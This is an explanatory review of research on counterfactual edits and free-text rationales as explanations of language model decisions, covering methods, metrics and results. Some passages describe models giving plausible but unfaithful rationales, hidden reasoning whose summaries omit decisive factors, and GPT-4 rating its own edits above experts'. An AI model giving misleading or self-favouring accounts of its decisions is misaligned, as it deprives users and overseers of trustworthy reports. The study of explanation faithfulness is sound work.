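# Counterfactual and Natural-Language Explanations of Language Model Decisions, and Whether They Help People

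## What is an explanation of a language model's decision supposed to do?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. People use these models to make or support decisions, for example when checking whether a claim is true or estimating a patient's risk of disease. An explanation of such a decision is information that helps a person understand why the model gave its answer. Two kinds matter most here. A *counterfactual explanation* is a changed version of the input for which the model would have given a different answer. A *rationale* is a reason for the answer, written in ordinary language. Either kind is a *self-explanation* if it comes from the model whose answer it explains.

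Nobody can read the reasons for a language model's answer directly from the program. Even the small network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built to predict law students' grades, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, had 40 artificial neurons and 941 adjustable weights. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights. Not every automatic system needs explaining. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave the example of machines that sort mail by postal code. People do without explanations when errors do little harm or when long use has shown that the system works. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations are needed when designers cannot fully specify what they want. For example, no one can list every way in which a medical system might fail or treat someone unfairly, so a good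 test score cannot rule out all such problems.

### One answer and several ways to explain it

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical case. A model reads about a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 135 mmHg, and answers that he is at high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to be different for the answer to be "low risk". A counterfactual explanation would be that the model would have answered "low risk" if his blood pressure had been 110 mmHg. A rationale might be, "The patient is 60 and his blood pressure is above the ideal range, and both raise the risk of heart disease."

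An older form of explanation highlights words in the input. Software scores each word's importance to the answer, for example by deleting the word and measuring how much the output changes, and then highlights the words with the highest scores. In the patient's description these might be "60-year-old" and "135". But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that isolated words cannot capture how parts of an input work together. The doctor would learn that 135 mattered, but not whether it mattered only because of the man's age, or how far it would have to fall to change the answer.

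The counterfactual shows her which way and how far the input would have to change to alter the decision. The rationale connects the facts to each other, and it can draw on medical knowledge that isn't in the description, which makes it harder to check. Anyone can test the counterfactual by replacing 135 with 110 and asking the model again, but a researcher can't test a general remark about healthy blood pressure by deleting it from the input, because the input never contained it.

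Mayne and colleagues ask two things of a counterfactual. It should be *valid*, meaning that the model changes its answer when given the altered description in a fresh conversation. It should usually also be *minimal*, meaning that it changes the description no more than the new answer requires. A blood pressure of 90 might produce "low risk" too, but the doctor would learn little from it about where the model's *decision boundary* lies, the line at which its answer changes, and the patient would have a harder target than he needs.

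### Why counterfactuals seem natural to people

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) develops a remark by David Hume into a precise account of a cause as something that makes a difference. One actual event depends causally on another if the first would not have occurred without the second. Lewis evaluated such "if" statements by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. "If A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world, meaning more similar to it overall, than any world with A but without C. It also holds trivially when A is impossible. In the worlds closest to the patient's own where his blood pressure is 110, his age, sex and cholesterol are unchanged. The counterfactual explanation is true if the model outputs "low risk" in those worlds.

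A counterfactual explanation describes the effect of one change when everything else stays the same. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s "Counterfactuals" (2019) gives the example of a match that would have lit if I had struck it, but not if I had struck it in a room without oxygen. Similarly, a model might answer "low risk" if a patient's blood pressure were 110, but not if the patient also had very high cholesterol.

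Lewis left open how to weigh one kind of similarity against another, and thought that some vagueness would always remain. Anyone who wants the "smallest" change to an input must therefore choose a measure of distance, and philosophers have not agreed on one. Lewis also thought that causation involves more than dependence. An event can belong to the chain that led to an effect even if something else would have brought about the effect without it. Similarly, if the patient's age and blood pressure are each enough for "high risk", changing only one doesn't change the answer, and a doctor who tried only single changes might conclude that neither mattered.

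Psychologists have found that people think in counterfactuals. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of more than 250 social science publications, describes an experiment in which participants watched two balls collide and judged what would have happened without the collision. Eye tracking showed their gaze following the path that one of the balls would have taken.

Miller's main conclusion is that people usually ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, even if they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller calls the event that occurred the fact and the alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door if the foil is that she left it closed, but a poor one if the foil is that she turned on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. Similarly, the doctor who asks "Why high risk?" needs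 one answer if she means "rather than low risk" and another if she means "when you called the last patient, with much the same readings, low risk".

The foil is an outcome, here "low risk", while the counterfactual is the changed input that would lead to it. Questions with a foil are often easier to answer, because the explainer only has to mention what separates the two outcomes. For example, the explainer can say that software labeled an animal a beetle rather than a spider because it had six legs, without mentioning wings or eyes. People also rarely want every cause. They pick out one or two, so a counterfactual that changes a single number suits them well.

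Miller himself cites two philosophers, Van Bouwel and Weber, who deny that every "why" question has a hidden foil; a curious person may want the whole story of how something came about. The research also deals mostly with how people explain things to one another. It gives a reason to expect that counterfactuals from a language model will help the doctor, but it doesn't show that they do.

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as explanations that companies could give, under the European Union's data protection rules, to people affected by automated decisions. Companies want to protect trade secrets, and most people would understand little of a network's inner workings. A counterfactual avoids both problems because it describes how the decision depends on facts outside the system. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would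 have granted it on £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the person understand the decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result next time.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that estimated diabetes risk from eight measurements. They found that a two-hour insulin level of 154.3 would have given one woman a score of 0.51, close to their target of 0.5. This result describes only the network, since they deliberately did not model how the measurements affect one another or the disease. Similarly, if the heart patient brings his blood pressure down to 110 and the counterfactual is valid, the model will classify him as low risk, but it would take medical evidence to know whether his heart is any safer.

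A single counterfactual can also mislead by what it leaves out. In the experiment with law students, the final counterfactuals for Black students changed their race along with their test scores, while those for white students changed only the scores. A white student who saw only his own explanation might have wrongly concluded that race played no part in the network's predictions. Another person might get a counterfactual that changes something he cannot alter, such as his age. Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals for this reason.

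### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing two virtues of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what made the model answer as it did. *Plausibility* is how convincing it seems to people. A third virtue, *usefulness*, is how much it helps people do things such as predict the model's answers or catch its errors. Sun calls usefulness "utility" and treats it as a separate dimension of quality.

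The patient example shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If his description arrived on a form from a cardiology ward, and the model would have answered "high risk" to anything on that form, any doctor would still accept the rationale about age and blood pressure. But the rationale would be unfaithful, because the form alone determined the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that this combination might be the worst of all. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

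A faithful rationale in the same situation would be that the form came from the cardiology ward. This is absurd as medicine but very useful, because the doctor can disregard the answer and the developers know what to repair. If the model had instead relied on age and blood pressure, the original rationale would be both faithful and plausible, but it might still be useless. The doctor already knew that both facts matter, and the rationale does not help her judge whether "high risk" is right for this man. Faithfulness also does not make an answer correct, since an explanation can be an accurate account of how the model reached a wrong one.

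An explanation can also be useful without being faithful, though this sounds less likely. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show that it is possible. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Any link between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will have some of this effect, so better decisions by users do not prove that explanations are faithful.

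Jacovi and Goldberg argued that asking people to rate faithfulness does not work either, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need it. They also doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so must be wrong somewhere. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and kinds of input, and to ask whether it is faithful enough to use.

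Plausibility depends on the reader. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, note that technical vocabulary may impress a layperson in a medical case where a doctor would spot the bad reasoning. They think self-explanations from language models are highly plausible and questionably faithful, but may still help people act. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This applies even to the invented highlighter, although its users do better. They do so only as long as the highlights track the model's accuracy, and they could not tell from the highlights if that stopped.

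Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest a use in which faithfulness matters less. A model could set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor, who would treat the text as an argument to check against the patient's record. Its value would depend on whether the evidence is sound, and hardly at all on how the model produced the text.

### Who wants explanations

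The doctor is a *user* of the model. She may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept this one answer. The patient is an *affected person*, who may never see the model and who wants to know what he can change or on what grounds he can object. A counterfactual about blood pressure helps him more than one about age, even if the one about age is closer to the original description by some measure of distance.

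Developers want to find faults, and a single patient's case is mostly a clue for them. The cardiology form becomes a serious finding if it turns out to have swayed thousands of answers. Auditors and regulators want to know whether a system treats people lawfully, which also takes more than one case. Wachter and colleagues thought that large-scale statistics would generally reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly distinguished explaining one decision from explaining a model's general patterns, and they expected people's needs to vary with their expertise and the time they have. Someone at a bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to study one for hours.

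Miller points out that an explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand, and that a less accurate but more convincing explanation can win more trust. He also warns that the experts who know a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson. If he is right, developers cannot tell whether an explanation is useful just by looking at it themselves.

### How researchers can test explanations

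Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations into three levels by how close they come to real use. At the most demanding level, real users do real tasks. For example, researchers would give doctors the model's answers with and without explanations and compare the diagnoses. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to know how much human-written explanations help with the same task. Such trials give the strongest evidence, but they take a lot of expensive expert time.

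At the middle level, people without special training do simplified tasks. They might choose the better of two explanations, which measures plausibility. They might read an explanation and a new input, then predict the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. How well they predict it is called the explanation's *simulatability*. In the heart disease case, volunteers would read the rationale about age and blood pressure, then guess the model's answer for a 45-year-old woman with a pressure of 150. They might also look at an input and the model's answer, then say what change to the input would alter the answer.

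The cheapest level replaces people with a formal measure, such as the share of counterfactuals that flip the model's answer or the number of words they change. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered this most appropriate after experiments with people had already shown that the type of explanation works, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical. They considered it an open problem which formal measures predict success on which real tasks. They imagined a large table with tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell, but conceded that filling it would be expensive because each cell requires a test in a real application.

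## How are counterfactual inputs for text generated?

Finding a counterfactual explanation is a search problem. Let x be the original input, f(x) the model's answer to it, and d(x, x′) the distance between x and a changed input x′. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, write the problem as:

x′ = arg min d(x, x′) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x)

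The counterfactual is the input closest to the original among all those to which the model gives a different answer. The condition on the right makes it valid, and minimizing the distance makes it minimal. A doctor who asks why the model answered "high risk" rather than "low risk" is asking about one specific alternative, so the condition becomes f(x′) = "low risk".

### Why text is harder than tables

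To find a counterfactual for a numerical input such as blood pressure, a program can lower the number a little at a time until the model's answer changes. Words can't be changed gradually, so a program that edits text has to try whole replacements, such as "awful" for "great". There are far too many to try them all. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 230-word film review has about 7 million versions that differ from it in one word and about 24 trillion that differ in two.

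Most of those versions are gibberish. A model may change its answer to a garbled review only because the text is unlike its training data, which would reveal little about how it handles normal reviews. For this reason, *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) required edits to be fluent.

Text also has no obvious measure of distance. Adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. The closest counterfactual by one measure may be far away by another. Practical methods approximate the closest counterfactual by generating plausible candidates and looking for one that changes the model's decision with few edits.

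### Searching with the model's gradients

MiCE, the method of Ross and colleagues, explains a classifier's answer using a second model, an editor that fills gaps in text. It starts by training the editor. It finds the words that matter most to the classifier by computing gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word. MiCE then hides the most important 20% to 55% of the words and trains the editor to restore them from the remaining text and the label. The editor thus learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative".

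To explain an answer, MiCE hides the important words again but puts the opposite label in front of the text. The editor fills the gaps in 15 different ways, and the classifier scores each result. MiCE repeats this with more or fewer words hidden, searching for the smallest share that flips the answer. If none of the edited texts flips it, MiCE keeps the three most promising ones and edits them again, for up to three rounds.

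Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on a favorable film review that praised the characters and the acting and ended with "7/10". MiCE changed the score to "4/10" and kept all the praise, and the classifier's prediction changed from "positive" to "negative". The classifier seemed to rely more on the score than on the rest of the review. Ross and colleagues then looked at 902 reviews whose predictions MiCE had flipped with very small edits. MiCE had removed and inserted numerical ratings much more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, so the fault was general.

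MiCE flipped the model's answer for all the film reviews, 99% of newsgroup posts and 92% of reading comprehension questions. On average, it changed 17%, 26% and 33% of the words, respectively. When it hid words at random, it had to change 26% of the words in a film review rather than 17%.

The search is slow, at about 15 seconds per review, because each round after the first involves 180 candidate texts. It also needs the classifier's gradients, which users of a commercial model usually cannot get. Ross and colleagues concede that the edits are not strictly minimal, since part of an edit might have been enough to flip the answer.

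### Generating edits by type

*Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) generates edits independently of the model to be explained. It is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user gives Polyjuice a sentence and can add one of eight codes for the type of edit, such as "negation", "insert" or "delete". The user can also mark the places to change. For the sentence "It is great for kids", the negation code can produce "It is not great for kids" or "It is great for no one". Polyjuice discards results to which GPT-2 assigns a much lower probability than the original. Crowd workers thought that native speakers had probably written 76% to 86% of the generated sentences, depending on the task.

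Polyjuice generates variations of a text without using the model being explained. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these variations only explain a model once someone runs the model on them and selects those that change its prediction most. Wu and colleagues use "counterfactual" more broadly, for any such variation, and argue that variations that leave the prediction unchanged can be just as informative. In their example, a classifier still predicted "positive" for "It is scary for kids".

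The method also depends on its training data. As *TIGTEC* (2023) notes, pairs of originals and counterfactuals do not exist for every classification task.

### Asking a language model for the edit

Large language models can edit text without special training. In *Towards LLM-guided Causal Explainability for Black-box Text Classifiers* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023), a language model first identifies hidden features of a text, which might include the writer's opinion of the acting, then finds the words connected with those features and edits them. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) shortens this to two steps. The language model first receives a text and a classifier's answer, and lists the words that caused the answer. The model is then prompted to produce a counterfactual by changing as few of those words as possible.

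Given the review of the war film, a language model might list "impressed", "outstanding" and "fun", and replace them with "bored", "wooden" and "dull". The result would be a believable negative review that still ended with "7/10". If the classifier relied on the score, it would still predict "positive", and the counterfactual would be invalid. The language model can identify words that would sway a reader, but it has no information about which parts of the text the classifier relies on.

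A language model can also fail at the easier task of listing the decisive words. *FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) tested the two-step method on news articles with Llama3-8B, a small open model. For 64.5% of the articles, the model's list of decisive words included some that did not appear in the article.

FitCF takes the important words from a classifier instead. Wang and colleagues used BERT, an older and smaller language model, which they had trained to sort texts by topic or sentiment. Standard software scores how much each word contributes to BERT's answer. FitCF then works in four steps:

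1. It groups the texts in a dataset by similarity and picks typical ones from each group.
2. A large language model edits these texts, guided by BERT's important words.
3. BERT classifies the originals and the edits, and FitCF drops the edits that did not change its answer.
4. The language model sees the surviving pairs as examples when it edits a new text.

With Llama3-8B on news articles, the two-step method flipped 93.5% of answers. One version of FitCF flipped 95.5% with smaller edits, making 0.19 changes per original word instead of 0.61. With the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the two-step method flipped 21.5%, while FitCF flipped between 39% and 77%, depending on how it scored the words. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of examples, FitCF's flip rate fell to between 13.5% and 18%, below that of the two-step method.

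The language model that wrote each edit also determined these flip rates, by comparing both texts and judging whether their categories differed. Testing validity requires running the edited text through the model being explained, so the rates don't measure how often BERT, which supplied the important words, would have changed its prediction.

### Whose answer has to change?

An edit can change the model's answer, the true label, or both. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Truth or Twist?*, stress this distinction. An explanation needs an edit that changes the model's answer. Researchers who want extra training data need an edit that changes the right answer, so that they can teach a classifier the difference. The film sentences and reviews above give an example of most combinations:

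| | A reader now finds the text negative | A reader still finds it positive |
|---|---|---|
| **The model now answers "negative"** | Valid; the model and the reader agree ("It is not great for kids") | Valid; exposes a shortcut ("7/10" becomes "4/10") |
| **The model still answers "positive"** | Invalid as an explanation; exposes an error ("It is scary for kids") | The edit changed nothing that matters |

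If an evaluator asks people whether the edited review is negative, the change from "7/10" to "4/10" fails even though it explains the classifier very well, while the believable negative review that still ends in "7/10" passes even though the edit doesn't change the classifier's prediction. A method would therefore score higher for changing what people consider important than for exposing the model's faults.

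The two kinds of edit differ in practice. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with experts' edits to 76 film reviews, which were meant to change the reviews' true sentiment, using only cases where the experts' edits had also flipped the classifier's prediction. The experts changed 15% of the words and MiCE changed a similar 18%, but on average MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that the experts had changed.

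### How researchers score the edits

The *flip rate* is the share of edits that change the answer. For N inputs it is

flip rate = (1/N) × the number of i for which f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ)

The *normalized edit distance* is the smallest number of words to insert, delete or replace, divided by the number of words in the original.

"It is great for kids" has five words, so each word inserted or replaced adds 1/5, or 0.2, to an edit's distance. "It is not great for kids" inserts one word and "It is scary for kids" replaces one, so each has a distance of 0.2. "It is great for no one" replaces one word and inserts another, so its distance is 0.4. The average is about 0.27. If the classifier labels the original positive and only the first edit negative, the flip rate is 1/3, or 33%. A reader would probably call all three edits negative, in which case the true label flips 100% of the time.

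The flip rate doesn't penalize an edit for replacing the whole text. Edit distance does, but it counts inserting "not" and inserting "very" as equally large changes. It also depends on what researchers divide by. Kalyvas and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, so their distance never exceeds 1. When researchers divide by the length of the original instead, the distance for a long rewrite can exceed 1.

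*Semantic similarity* measures how close two texts are in meaning. Another model converts each text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the researcher measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. Paraphrases score well, but a counterfactual sometimes has to change the meaning substantially. Kalyvas and colleagues found that this happens in natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Changing the answer there often requires changing who does what. Larger models' counterfactuals changed the answer more often on this task but were no closer in meaning to the original texts.

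Researchers usually measure *fluency* by perplexity, which is low when a language model finds the text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wordᵢ | earlier words))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, so a bland rewrite can score better than a careful edit, and a natural but slangy tweet scores badly.

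*Diversity* measures how much several edits of one text differ from each other, often by counting the word sequences they share. Diverse edits can still be nonsensical. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the gap-filling model T5 produced more varied edits than Polyjuice, but it replaced "for kids" with fillers such as "idea".

### What the comparisons found

An early study of prompting, *Prompting Large Language Models for Counterfactual Generation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023), found language models promising in most cases but weak on complex tasks. In *LLMs for Generating and Evaluating Counterfactuals*, Nguyen, Youssef and colleagues (2024) compared counterfactuals written by models of the time with ones written by people. They showed each model a similar text that a person had edited, and told it to find the important words, choose replacements and insert them. They used separate classifiers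 to check whether the edits changed the label.

| Who made the edits | Film reviews: flip rate | Film reviews: edit distance | Inference: flip rate | Hate speech: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.7% | 0.14 | 79.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.5% | 0.16 | 41.5% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4 | 94.0% | 0.29 | 65.9% | 76.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 93.5% | 1.37 | 46.6% | produced none |
| Mistral 7B | 95.1% | 1.06 | 44.1% | 67.4% |

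(The inference column covers edits to the second sentence of each pair.)

Most of the models were better than the crowd workers at flipping the sentiment of film reviews, but they rewrote much more of the text. Llama 2 70B made more changes than the review had words, though its text still had a lower perplexity than the human edits. On the other tasks, the models did worse than the crowd workers. Some of their flips were also trivial, since a model asked to make one sentence follow from another sometimes just copied the other sentence.

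The crowd workers' flip rates are hard to interpret because the workers were trying to change the true label, so when an edit did not flip the classifier's prediction, the classifier may have been wrong. Using the edits as training data gives clearer evidence about the true labels. A natural language inference classifier had an accuracy of 72% on ordinary examples. Adding the human edits to its training data raised this to 77%, while adding GPT-4's edits lowered it to 64%.

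Nguyen and colleagues also tested language models as *model judges*, which replace human raters. When given human edits with deliberately wrong labels, GPT-4 accepted about 40% of the labels on inference but only 1% on film reviews. It also tended to give its own edits the highest scores. The researchers looked at 14 film reviews where GPT-4 had rated its own edit above an expert's, and disagreed with it on 12. They suspected that safety training was one reason, since GPT-4 had removed violent or sexual content irrelevant to the task.

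*Truth or Twist?* examined which model should check whether an edit has changed the true label. Wang and colleagues used five models to write edits and 15 to judge them, and asked 90 people to label a sample. The judges that agreed best with people came from a different model family than the writer and had no special training on the task. They came closest to the human result about twice as often as they came furthest from it. Judges with special training came furthest more often than closest, although they were among the most accurate on ordinary texts.

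Even the best judges differed from people by about 23 percentage points on average. The people were an imperfect standard too, since they agreed with each other only moderately. They also said that every inference edit had changed the label, and Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. Some edits have no clear label, such as an attempt to turn sports news into business news in which the baseball pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals".

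This advice applies to training data. For an explanation, the right checker is the model being explained, because the counterfactual is about that model's answer. An independent judge cannot replace it, however well the judge agrees with people.

The way flips are checked may also explain why two studies disagree about the effect of model size. In *FitCF*, the largest model had the lowest flip rates on news. Wang and colleagues thought that it understood context too well for superficial edits to work. For example, it had added "The Olympics" to the headline of an article about the housing sector, which was still clearly a business story. Kalyvas and colleagues asked ten models to flip their own answers, then had each model classify the edited text afresh. They found that larger models succeeded more often. The two studies also used different tasks, so the method of checking may not be the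 whole reason.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tested naming the decisive words before editing. This made the edits smaller and moved them toward the words that people had marked as evidence, but the edits flipped the models' own answers less often. The counterfactuals therefore explained the models less well, even though they looked better to people.

The choice of generator can also affect tests of other kinds of explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, changed yes/no questions in several ways and measured how much an explanation of the original answer helped model judges predict the answer to the new question. Explanations usually helped a weaker judge most when a key term was replaced with a related one. For a stronger judge, changes such as "all birds" to "some birds" gave some of the largest and steadiest gains. Adding background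 facts to the question left explanations little room to help the stronger judge, which already predicted 63% of those answers without an explanation.

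## How are free-text rationales produced?

Researchers train or prompt a model to write free-text rationales, because a program can't find one the way it can find a counterfactual, by editing the input until the answer changes. How much the text reveals about the decision depends on whether the model writes it before or after the answer, and on what the training rewards.

### Learning from explanations that people wrote

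*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs used in natural language inference. Crowd workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words they thought decided the label, and wrote a reason using at least half of those words. For the contradictory pair "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed", the worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." Camburu and colleagues replaced explanations that merely repeated the two sentences, and estimated that about 10% of the final set were wrong.

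They then trained networks to produce both labels and explanations, in two different orders. Let x be the sentence pair, y the label and z the rationale, and let p(z | x, y) be the probability of a rationale given the pair and the label. The two designs are:

- predict, then explain: y ~ p(y | x), then z ~ p(z | x, y)
- explain, then predict: z ~ p(z | x), then y ~ p(y | z)

The network that predicted first was right about 84% of the time, the same as a network that gave no explanations. When its label was right, only 35% of its explanations were correct. The network that explained first was right about 82% of the time, but 64% of its explanations were correct. Camburu and colleagues had also tuned the predict-first network for accurate labels and the explain-first network for good explanations. The explain-first network also had an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on particular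 words. Without attention, 50% of its explanations were correct.

An explanation counts as "correct" here if it gives a good reason for the label, so correctness is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Training rewarded both networks for writing what people had written, but never checked whether the text matched how the network reached its label. In this dataset, for example, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, so a network could use that word as a shortcut to the label and still learn to write that nobody can sleep and play football at the same time.

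Explaining first guarantees that the label depends on the explanation, because the part of the system that chose the label received only that text. It doesn't show how the system produced the explanation. A network given only the human explanations identified the label 97% of the time, so the explaining network could choose a label by a shortcut and pass it on through words such as "implies" or "cannot". Shortcuts alone rarely produced a good explanation, though. A network given only the second sentence of each pair got 66 of 100 labels right, but fewer than 7 of 100 explanations.

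Camburu and colleagues also tried grading the explanations automatically with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. The predict-first network scored 22.4 against two human explanations, almost the same as a third human explanation (22.5), even though about two-thirds of the network's explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues therefore relied on grading by hand.

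### Asking a language model for its reasons

A large language model can explain an answer without special training if a user asks it to. Suppose a model answers "high risk" for the heart patient and his doctor then asks why. The reply is a *post-hoc rationale*, which can't have influenced the answer because it came afterward. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models have no access to the process that produced their answers, so such a reply is unlikely to come from introspection. It can still carry information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior, as did its reasoning traces.

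The doctor could also ask the model to reason before it answers. This *chain of thought* can influence the answer, since it is part of the input when the model generates the answer. Sun notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to improve performance, for example in arithmetic, and only later treated the text as an explanation. The answer y comes from p(y | x, z), where x is the patient's description and z is the reasoning, so it can depend on both. In the earlier example, the model could base its answer on the cardiology form alone, whatever it had written about blood pressure.

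*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *causal faithfulness*, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, from *explanatory faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects what drove the decision. A chain of thought can have one without the other. For example, the cardiology form might lead the model to write a one-sided argument about blood pressure, and that argument might then produce the answer "high risk". The answer would depend on the reasoning, but a doctor reading it would not learn that the form had influenced the decision.

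Some commercial systems hide the chain of thought and show users a summary of it. The summary is written only for the reader, so it could not have influenced the answer as the hidden reasoning could. The reasoning may omit something that mattered, and the summary may then omit part of the reasoning. If the hidden text mentioned the cardiology form once among many remarks about the patient's health, a short summary might leave it out, and the doctor would have no way to notice the omission.

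Asking for an explanation may also change the model's answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues draw this conclusion from studies in which the request made language models less accurate. A doctor who asks for an answer and a reason in the same prompt may therefore get an explanation of an answer that the model would not otherwise have given. Asking afterward avoids this problem, but then the rationale played no part in the decision.

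### Building rationales from evidence about the model

Another approach is to measure which parts of the input mattered to the model and use the result to guide the rationale. In the simplest version, a language model turns importance scores into sentences. Two more elaborate methods, both reprinted in Sun's thesis, use this evidence while generating the rationale.

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, worked with T5 and BART, two older language models. Their method, G-Tex, has four steps:

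1. It trains a model to predict labels only.
2. It extracts the important parts of each input from this model's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one word when it processes another. These parts can be single words, pairs of words, or pairs of phrases. Each pair takes one member from each part of the input.
3. It builds a graph in which every word is a point and lines connect the important ones.
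4. It adds a layer to the model that mixes information between connected words, and trains the model on human explanations to produce a label followed by a rationale.

For example, one pair in the data describes a woman asleep at home and a woman making a shushing sign to a camera. If the first model's attention linked "asleep" to "sign", the graph would connect them, which should make the final model more likely to mention both.

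Yuan and colleagues tested the rationales by inserting random adjectives into the input. If an insertion changed the answer, a faithful rationale should mention the new word. The table compares ordinary training with the best version of G-Tex for T5, on e-SNLI and on ComVE, a task in which the model picks out the statement that goes against common sense. The first row can be calculated from the other two.

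| | e-SNLI, ordinary | e-SNLI, G-Tex | ComVE, ordinary | G-Tex, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs where an inserted word changed the answer | 37% | 30% | 75% | 63% |
| Share of those where a rationale omitted the word | 48% | 33% | 92% | 91% |
| Share of all inputs with such an omission | 18% | 10% | 69% | 57% |

The rationales mentioned the decisive word more often on e-SNLI. They hardly improved on ComVE, where the drop in the bottom row came mainly from the model changing its answer less often. On a third dataset, of commonsense questions, every method used with BART failed the test on every input where the test applied.

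G-Tex also has a design weakness, because the important words come from the model trained in step 1, while the answer and rationale come from the model trained in step 4, which may work differently.

Three doctoral students rated 100 rationales from each version on a seven-point scale and found little difference. On e-SNLI, overall quality was 6.28 with ordinary training, and 6.06, 6.37 and 6.26 when single words, word pairs and phrase pairs, respectively, guided the text. The students' ratings agreed only weakly. G-Tex slightly raised the rationales' similarity to human explanations on e-SNLI, but Yuan and colleagues measured this partly with a version of BLEU, which Camburu and colleagues had found unreliable on the same data.

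### Explaining why a model is unsure

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that gives a model a claim and two passages of evidence, and produces a verdict with an explanation of the model's uncertainty. A fact-checker who learns only that a model is 60% sure of its verdict doesn't know which evidence to look at again.

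CLUE first measures the uncertainty as entropy, using the probabilities that the model assigns to "supports", "refutes" and "neutral":

u = −Σ p(y | x) log p(y | x)

If the probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, u is about 0.11. If they are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, u is about 0.94, close to its maximum of 1.10.

Next, CLUE uses attention weights to find linked phrases in the claim and the passages, and another language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. If the claim is that vitamin D prevents colds, CLUE might link "fewer colds" in one passage with "no difference" in the other and label them as disagreeing. CLUE then uses the three most important pairs to prompt the model to give a verdict and then explain how the pairs affect its confidence. A second version of CLUE also steers the model while it writes, by sharply reducing the attention that parts of the model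 give to words outside the chosen phrases.

CLUE's explanations are less closely tied to the model's uncertainty than they may seem. CLUE selects phrases for their importance to the answer, and the prompt does not include the entropy score. The model still generates its own explanation of why those phrases create uncertainty.

To test the explanations, Sun and colleagues inserted random words into the input and measured how much each one changed the entropy. They calculated the correlation between that change and whether the explanation mentioned the word. Across three models and two datasets, the correlation was between −0.13 and −0.03 for an ordinary prompt, between 0.01 and 0.09 for CLUE without steering, and between 0.02 and 0.10 for CLUE with steering. CLUE's correlations were always higher than the ordinary prompt's, but even the highest was weak. The explanations also mentioned at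 most 44% of the phrase pairs that the prompt supplied.

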